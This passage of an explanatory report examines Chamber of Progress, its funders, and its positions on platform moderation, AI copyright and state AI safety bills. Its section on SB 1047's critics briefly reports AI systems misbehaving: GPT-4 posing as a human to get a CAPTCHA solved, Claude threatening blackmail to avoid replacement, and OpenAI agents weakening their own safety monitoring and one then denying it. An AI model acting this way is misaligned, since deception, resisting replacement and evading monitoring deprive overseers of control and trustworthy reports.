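Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of Chamber of Progress, says Google and other tech giants "established" the group, whereas Kovacevich describes himself as the founder. Both accounts are partly right, since he built and runs the organization, but companies were already funding it when it launched.

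The leaked Google recruiting email is the best-known evidence of informal influence. Politico reported it on April 30, 2021, and called the relationship between the company and the group "fairly cozy". The email shows a funder helping to find staff for a group that was supposed to be independent of it, but it doesn't show Google choosing a policy. Trade associations regularly talk to their funders, and some closeness to Kovacevich's former employer was to be expected. But a company that helps choose the people who write a group's positions can influence those positions without having a vote on them.

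Funding is harder to judge because Chamber of Progress doesn't disclose what each partner pays. One company might provide a twentieth of the group's budget or half of it. The one-year surge in revenue in 2022 suggests that one or more backers paid for a particular campaign on top of their usual dues. If so, those backers influenced which campaigns the group could afford, even if they had no say in its arguments.

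The clearest test would be for the group to oppose a bill that a major partner was openly lobbying for. The nearest case is the dispute over who should check children's ages online. Meta, Facebook's parent company, wants app stores to do it, which would put the burden on Apple and Google. Those two companies say that individual apps are better placed to do it. In 2025 Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws that made app stores responsible, and Meta lobbied for at least two of them.

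Meta left Chamber of Progress in 2024. Since then, the group has campaigned more aggressively against all age-verification bills, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025). In the same article, Kovacevich criticized Meta's strategy, saying that "most legislators don't want to intervene in a squabble between big tech giants".

This is weak evidence of independence. The group took its harder line after Meta had stopped funding it, and it opposed the app-store bills alongside Apple and Google, which were still funding it. The evidence would be stronger if Meta had left because the group refused to change its position, but the article doesn't give Meta's reason for leaving.

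The group survived the loss. Its revenue still rose in 2024, and it had large savings. Partners that threaten to leave now have less leverage than Microsoft had over the Internet Association, unless they pay a very large share of the budget.

CCIA and NetChoice offer better examples of independence from funders, though neither claims as much of it as Chamber of Progress does. Meta belongs to both. Two people familiar with the matter told a reporter that Meta tried and failed to persuade CCIA to stop opposing bills that Meta supported. NetChoice opposes every age-verification law, regardless of who must check ages. In July 2025 it had 10 active lawsuits over age verification, some against laws that Meta preferred.

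A board of member companies can therefore resist one of its members, at least when rivals such as Apple and Google sit on it. There is no equally clear public case of Chamber of Progress opposing a company that was still paying it. Its support for higher merger fees went against Facebook's interests, but that is a milder disagreement than a fight over a bill that a partner company is lobbying for.

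### The Texas social media law

The groups often want the same result but argue for it differently. In September 2021 Texas passed HB 20, which barred the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Its Republican supporters said the platforms were censoring conservatives. NetChoice and CCIA sued within weeks on behalf of members the law would regulate. In October Chamber of Progress and other tech industry groups supported the suit.

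All of them relied on the First Amendment, which the plaintiffs said gives a platform, like a newspaper, the right to decide what to publish. Beyond that, their appeals differed. NetChoice said it was fighting to protect "Texas consumers, small businesses and free speech online". This suited a group with conservative allies, because the law promised to protect free speech and NetChoice used the same principle to treat the state as the censor.

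Chamber of Progress emphasized the posts that platforms would have to leave up. It generally defends moderation by saying that Americans want social media "free from hate speech and dangerous misinformation". Many Democrats were angry with Facebook for removing too little and didn't want to defend its rights. The group gave them a reason to side with the company anyway, since a platform that can't discriminate by viewpoint may have to carry racist posts.

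NetChoice and CCIA had to convince judges and show that the law would harm their members. Chamber of Progress was not a party to the case and could write partly for a political audience. It has also looked for allies outside the industry on similar issues, for example by joining what it called a "civic society and tech coalition" against a Pennsylvania bill on teenagers' use of social media.

Kovacevich predicted in early 2022 that the Republican laws would backfire and that courts would affirm the platforms' right to set their own rules. He was largely right about the principle. In July 2024 a majority of the Supreme Court said the First Amendment protects platforms when they choose which posts to show in their main feeds. But the court sent the Texas case and a similar one from Florida back to the lower courts without deciding whether either law could stand.

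The group has continued to support NetChoice in court, including against Democrats. Chamber of Progress' *Other Resources* lists a November 2022 brief supporting a NetChoice and CCIA petition to the Supreme Court, and a March 2023 brief in NetChoice's suit against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on children's privacy and safety online. A Democratic legislature had passed that law, so the group had to persuade Democrats that their own side had made a mistake.

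## How the group moved from general tech policy to AI regulation

When Kovacevich described Chamber of Progress's work to Frost and Lagana in January 2022, he did not include AI. The closest item in his three areas of work was self-driving cars, which run on AI, but he discussed the problem of getting permission to operate them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2023 Chamber of Progress had taken up generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. The group already had an interest in the subject because its partners Google, Amazon and Meta were all building AI models. Nvidia and Midjourney also became partners, though it isn't clear when.

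### Copyright and "Generate and Create"

The group's early AI work was on copyright, a subject Kovacevich knew from Google. In 2023 the US Copyright Office was studying, among other things, whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works without permission. Chamber of Progress' *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023) summarizes the comments the group filed on October 30. The group argued that generative AI needed no new copyright legislation, that the law should not protect an artist's style, and that training doesn't disrupt the market for existing works.

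The group also said that intermediate copying, which a computer does on the way to making something new, "has always been fair use". That is too strong, because US courts decide case by case whether copying qualifies as fair use, the exception that allows some unlicensed copying.

In the same release, the group welcomed a ruling that day in a suit by artists against several image-generator companies, including Midjourney. It said the judge had rejected the copyright claims. The judge had dismissed most of them but let the central claim against Stability AI go ahead.

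Chamber of Progress then launched a public campaign, "Generate and Create", on June 6, 2024, according to a Hollywood Reporter article quoted in *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use* (Currier, 2024). On its website, Generate & Create, the campaign argues that AI lets people make art without the resources of a major studio or label. The campaign made its fish mascot with Midjourney and its theme song with Suno, an AI music service. The artists it features include a disabled veteran who wrote a book with AI.

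As usual, the group presented wider access to a technology as the progressive goal. But many of its opponents were working artists and writers who wanted a say in how companies used their work, which is also a progressive cause. On the website, the group calls them "opponents of fair use" and promises to fight their lawsuits as well as new legislation.

The American Prospect article *'Progressive' Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Currier, October 2025) describes a further step in that fight. The appeal to Trump was awkward for a group that exists to win over Democrats, although only his administration could act on it.

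### The case against SB 1047

The group's largest fight over AI safety was in California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than almost any model then available had used. The bill covered extreme harms, such as weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million in damage.

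Chamber of Progress (2024) opposed California's SB 1047 in a March 11 letter to the state Senate Judiciary Committee. Todd O'Boyle, who signed the letter, praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but criticized nearly everything else in the bill.

His main complaint was that the bill regulated developers instead of the people who misuse their models. He had some grounds for this, because the bill treated a capability as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. A developer can't foresee every modification, especially if anyone can download the model and retrain it. The group's campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, quotes a critic who compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

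The comparison leaves out that a developer chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to release it. Punishing the user after a mass-casualty attack would also come too late. Wiener replied to such criticism that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for these dangers. O'Boyle also exaggerated when he wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", since the bill covered only extreme harms.

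O'Boyle also objected that it was effectively impossible to certify a model as safe before training it, because no one yet knows what it will be able to do. Under the bill, developers were to decide at that stage whether they could make a "positive safety determination", which meant ruling out hazardous capabilities with a margin for error. O'Boyle was probably right about the difficulty, but a developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model with safeguards, including cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan.

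The campaign page added that developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison. It suggested that a developer who failed to imagine a future misuse could be charged with perjury. Wiener denied that the bill threatened developers with prison in this way. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not qualify.

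Legislators later removed both the safety determination and the perjury provision. The final bill still required a safety plan before training, but it required the assessment of dangerous capabilities only before the model's use or release. It also required "reasonable care" instead of near-certainty. These changes addressed much of O'Boyle's second objection. Chamber of Progress said in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that it had raised concerns in hearings and throughout the amendment process, but many other opponents had pressed the same points.

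The letter's weakest argument was that SB 1047 favored the largest companies. O'Boyle based it on the bill's lighter treatment of "derivative" models, which developers build on top of existing ones. But startups often build derivative models because they can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so the lighter treatment would have helped many of them. A newcomer training its own frontier model would have had more trouble absorbing compliance costs than Google, but amendments later limited the bill to models that cost over $100 million to train, which few startups could afford. Google and Meta, both partners of the group in 2024, were far more likely to have to comply.

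Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons that only partly matched those in the letter. In his veto message, he objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its AI in a high-risk setting, which was close to O'Boyle's preference for regulating applications. But he also worried that the bill covered too few models, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and he said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

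### "No basis in reality"

Newsom and Chamber of Progress disagreed sharply on that last point. O'Boyle had written that SB 1047 would make developers engage in "speculative fiction" about "machines run amok" and "computer models spun out of control". He said these nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality".

There was already some evidence to the contrary. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, describes several early cases. In tests OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialized training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and the chatbots explained how to make them. These were small demonstrations, and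 having instructions is far from having a working weapon, but they gave the concern some basis.

By August 2024 the group had signed a more careful statement, a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) that asked Newsom for a veto. The letter called the harms "theoretical" and said nobody had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties, which was a reasonable description of the record. It also cited research that language models can't learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if correct, that finding has little to do with the letter's own example of a person using a model to build a weapon.

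Later evidence contradicts O'Boyle's wording more strongly. The committee's analysis also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude was told that an engineer was about to replace it and indicated that it intended to blackmail the engineer. In 2026 similar problems appeared outside experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

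None of this amounts to the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and experts still disagree about how likely those are. But models sometimes act outside their developers' control, a possibility the letter had dismissed altogether.

### How the four trade groups lined up

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, usually on opposite sides of the partisan divide, both signed the August letter, as did free-market groups such as R Street Institute and TechFreedom. On September 6, CCIA and TechNet joined a separate veto request that the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote for a coalition of mainstream business groups.

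Both letters complained mainly that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse, but the September letter was more open to regulation. It described efforts to promote AI safety as critical, said many members of the groups that signed it had supported the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments, and suggested that California adopt a similar order or bill the following year. It also warned, as Newsom did in his veto, that judging models by their size would miss smaller dangerous ones.

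Some Democrats in Congress shared Chamber of Progress's opposition to SB 1047. The group's August letter quoted eight California members who had written to Newsom against the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". The group's response to SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, is a harder test of whether it wanted better regulation or less regulation.

SB 53 drew on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after the veto. The bill mainly required disclosure. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers had to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine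 from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns.

Most of O'Boyle's objections to SB 1047 didn't apply to SB 53. The new bill didn't require developers to certify that a model was safe, and it fined them for breaking their own disclosure rules or safety plans, not for what a user did. Smaller companies had lighter duties. The bill still regulated developers, but mostly by requiring them to explain what they were doing. Anthropic supported it and said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed similar practices.

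In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless listed Chamber of Progress as opposed. It listed CCIA and TechNet as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if specific changes were made. NetChoice was not on the list. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after amendments the week before. Chamber of Progress's listing is more likely to be outdated than those of CCIA and TechNet, whose joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce discussed the latest amendments in detail. The committee's analysis included their arguments but none from Chamber of Progress.

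CCIA and TechNet wanted more protection for trade secrets, 60 days to correct violations and clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified. They also objected to the revenue threshold, because a small company could build a dangerous model. Newsom's experts had likewise cautioned against rules based on a developer's size. But the year before, CCIA and TechNet had signed a letter warning that SB 1047 would hurt startups. A bill that satisfied both complaints would be hard to write, though they aren't strictly contradictory.

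Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. In his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said the law showed that the state could protect communities while the AI industry continued to thrive. Chamber of Progress says it wants something very similar from regulation.

### New York's RAISE Act and chatbot rules

In May 2025, Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice again signed a joint letter, this time against New York's RAISE Act. R Street Institute (2025), which also signed, published the letter. The bill required safety plans and incident reports, and the version they opposed also required annual independent audits. The signers said these requirements would slow down releases and burden startups. They repeated the argument about misuse by third parties, and preferred industry best practices, safety research and enforcement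 of existing laws. They also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed university project, if advanced models were so dangerous. This was a fair question about the bill's consistency, but it didn't justify exempting other developers.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes. Her replacement text was nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After negotiations, she signed the act on December 19, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The compromise thus followed a California law that Chamber of Progress had opposed. The group has no clear public position on the rewritten act.

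| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act (May 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed, asked for veto | Opposed | Opposed |
| NetChoice | Opposed, asked for veto | Opposed | Not listed |
| CCIA | Opposed, asked for veto | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Opposed, asked for veto | Did not sign the joint letter | Oppose unless amended |

Chamber of Progress's position on chatbots is also unclear. California enacted SB 243, which regulates chatbots' interactions with minors, in the same year as SB 53. CCIA (2025) warned that the burden of complying with both laws could slow AI development and restrict access to digital tools, but no comparable statement by the group on SB 243 is known.

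### Blue Horizon and the fight over federal preemption

Chamber of Progress named its September 2025 outreach to Democrats the Blue Horizon Project. The project's leader, Dave Vorland, worked on defense policy in the Biden administration, according to Perry World House's *Dave Vorland*. He made the project's case in the CalMatters commentary *Democrats have lost Silicon Valley* (2026). Vorland repeated Kovacevich's account of the party's turn after 2016 and wrote that Democrats' conversations about AI "often started from fear rather than opportunity". He called for "pro-innovation progressivism", with "guardrails where necessary", but did not say which guardrails on AI he considered necessary.

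By then the main national dispute was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. AI companies generally prefer one set of rules, and one complaint in the RAISE letter was that New York could become a de facto national regulator. But Congress had repeatedly failed to agree on preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

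In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a bipartisan draft bill on AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte's office presented the bill as a federal framework for governing AI. More than 130 unions and advocacy groups asked Congress to reject it, saying in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) that it would freeze state action for three years over "a patchwork that has not materialized". New York's decision to copy California supports their claim about the patchwork, but CCIA counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025 alone, though that count isn't limited to rules for developers.

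The draft also failed to win over Democrats friendlier to the industry. House Democrats had set up the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, whose leaders included Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, and some advocacy groups had attacked those leaders for their ties to big tech. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), Lieu said the commission aimed to get a federal standard passed. But on the day the draft came out, the commission announced that it did not support it. The commission's *STATEMENT* (2026) said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

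Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their framework in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold. It would have stopped states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for those developers. In November Trahan announced a change that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA has campaigned for preemption using an estimate, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

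Chamber of Progress has been much less visible on the bill, and no statement from it for or against the June draft or the FRONTIER Act has come to light. Silence would be understandable, because its partners would benefit from a single national rule, but many of the Democrats it wants to influence see preemption as a gift to those companies.

### Whether Democratic voters like AI

In 2022, Kovacevich claimed that Democratic voters like tech more than their politicians do, basing this mostly on services that people had used for years. Vorland extended the claim to a period dominated by AI, writing that Democratic voters "remain pro-technology", but cited no polling on AI.

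The polling is unfavorable. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Some Democrats have already campaigned on similar concerns. Axios reported that criticism of data centers had been a winning message for Mikie Sherrill and Abigail Spanberger, who were elected governors of New Jersey and Virginia in 2025.

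When discussing big tech with the Technology Policy Institute, Kovacevich said that "the details really matter", which is a reasonable answer to polls of this kind. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may still use it every day, and may not support any particular bill. But the same answer weakens his own side's argument, because liking a chatbot doesn't show what a voter thinks of SB 53. Voters' belief that AI is developing too fast is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Democrats' caution about it comes mainly from activists and staff.

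Chamber of Progress also has competition for the center-left position on AI. In July 2026, former Obama and Biden officials started the American Innovation Policy Forum to define that position before the 2028 election. Its founder, Alex Roark, told Axios (*Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*) about a huge data center planned in Utah while the governor was asking residents to save water. The forum plans to hold listening sessions around the country on such concerns before it recommends any policy.
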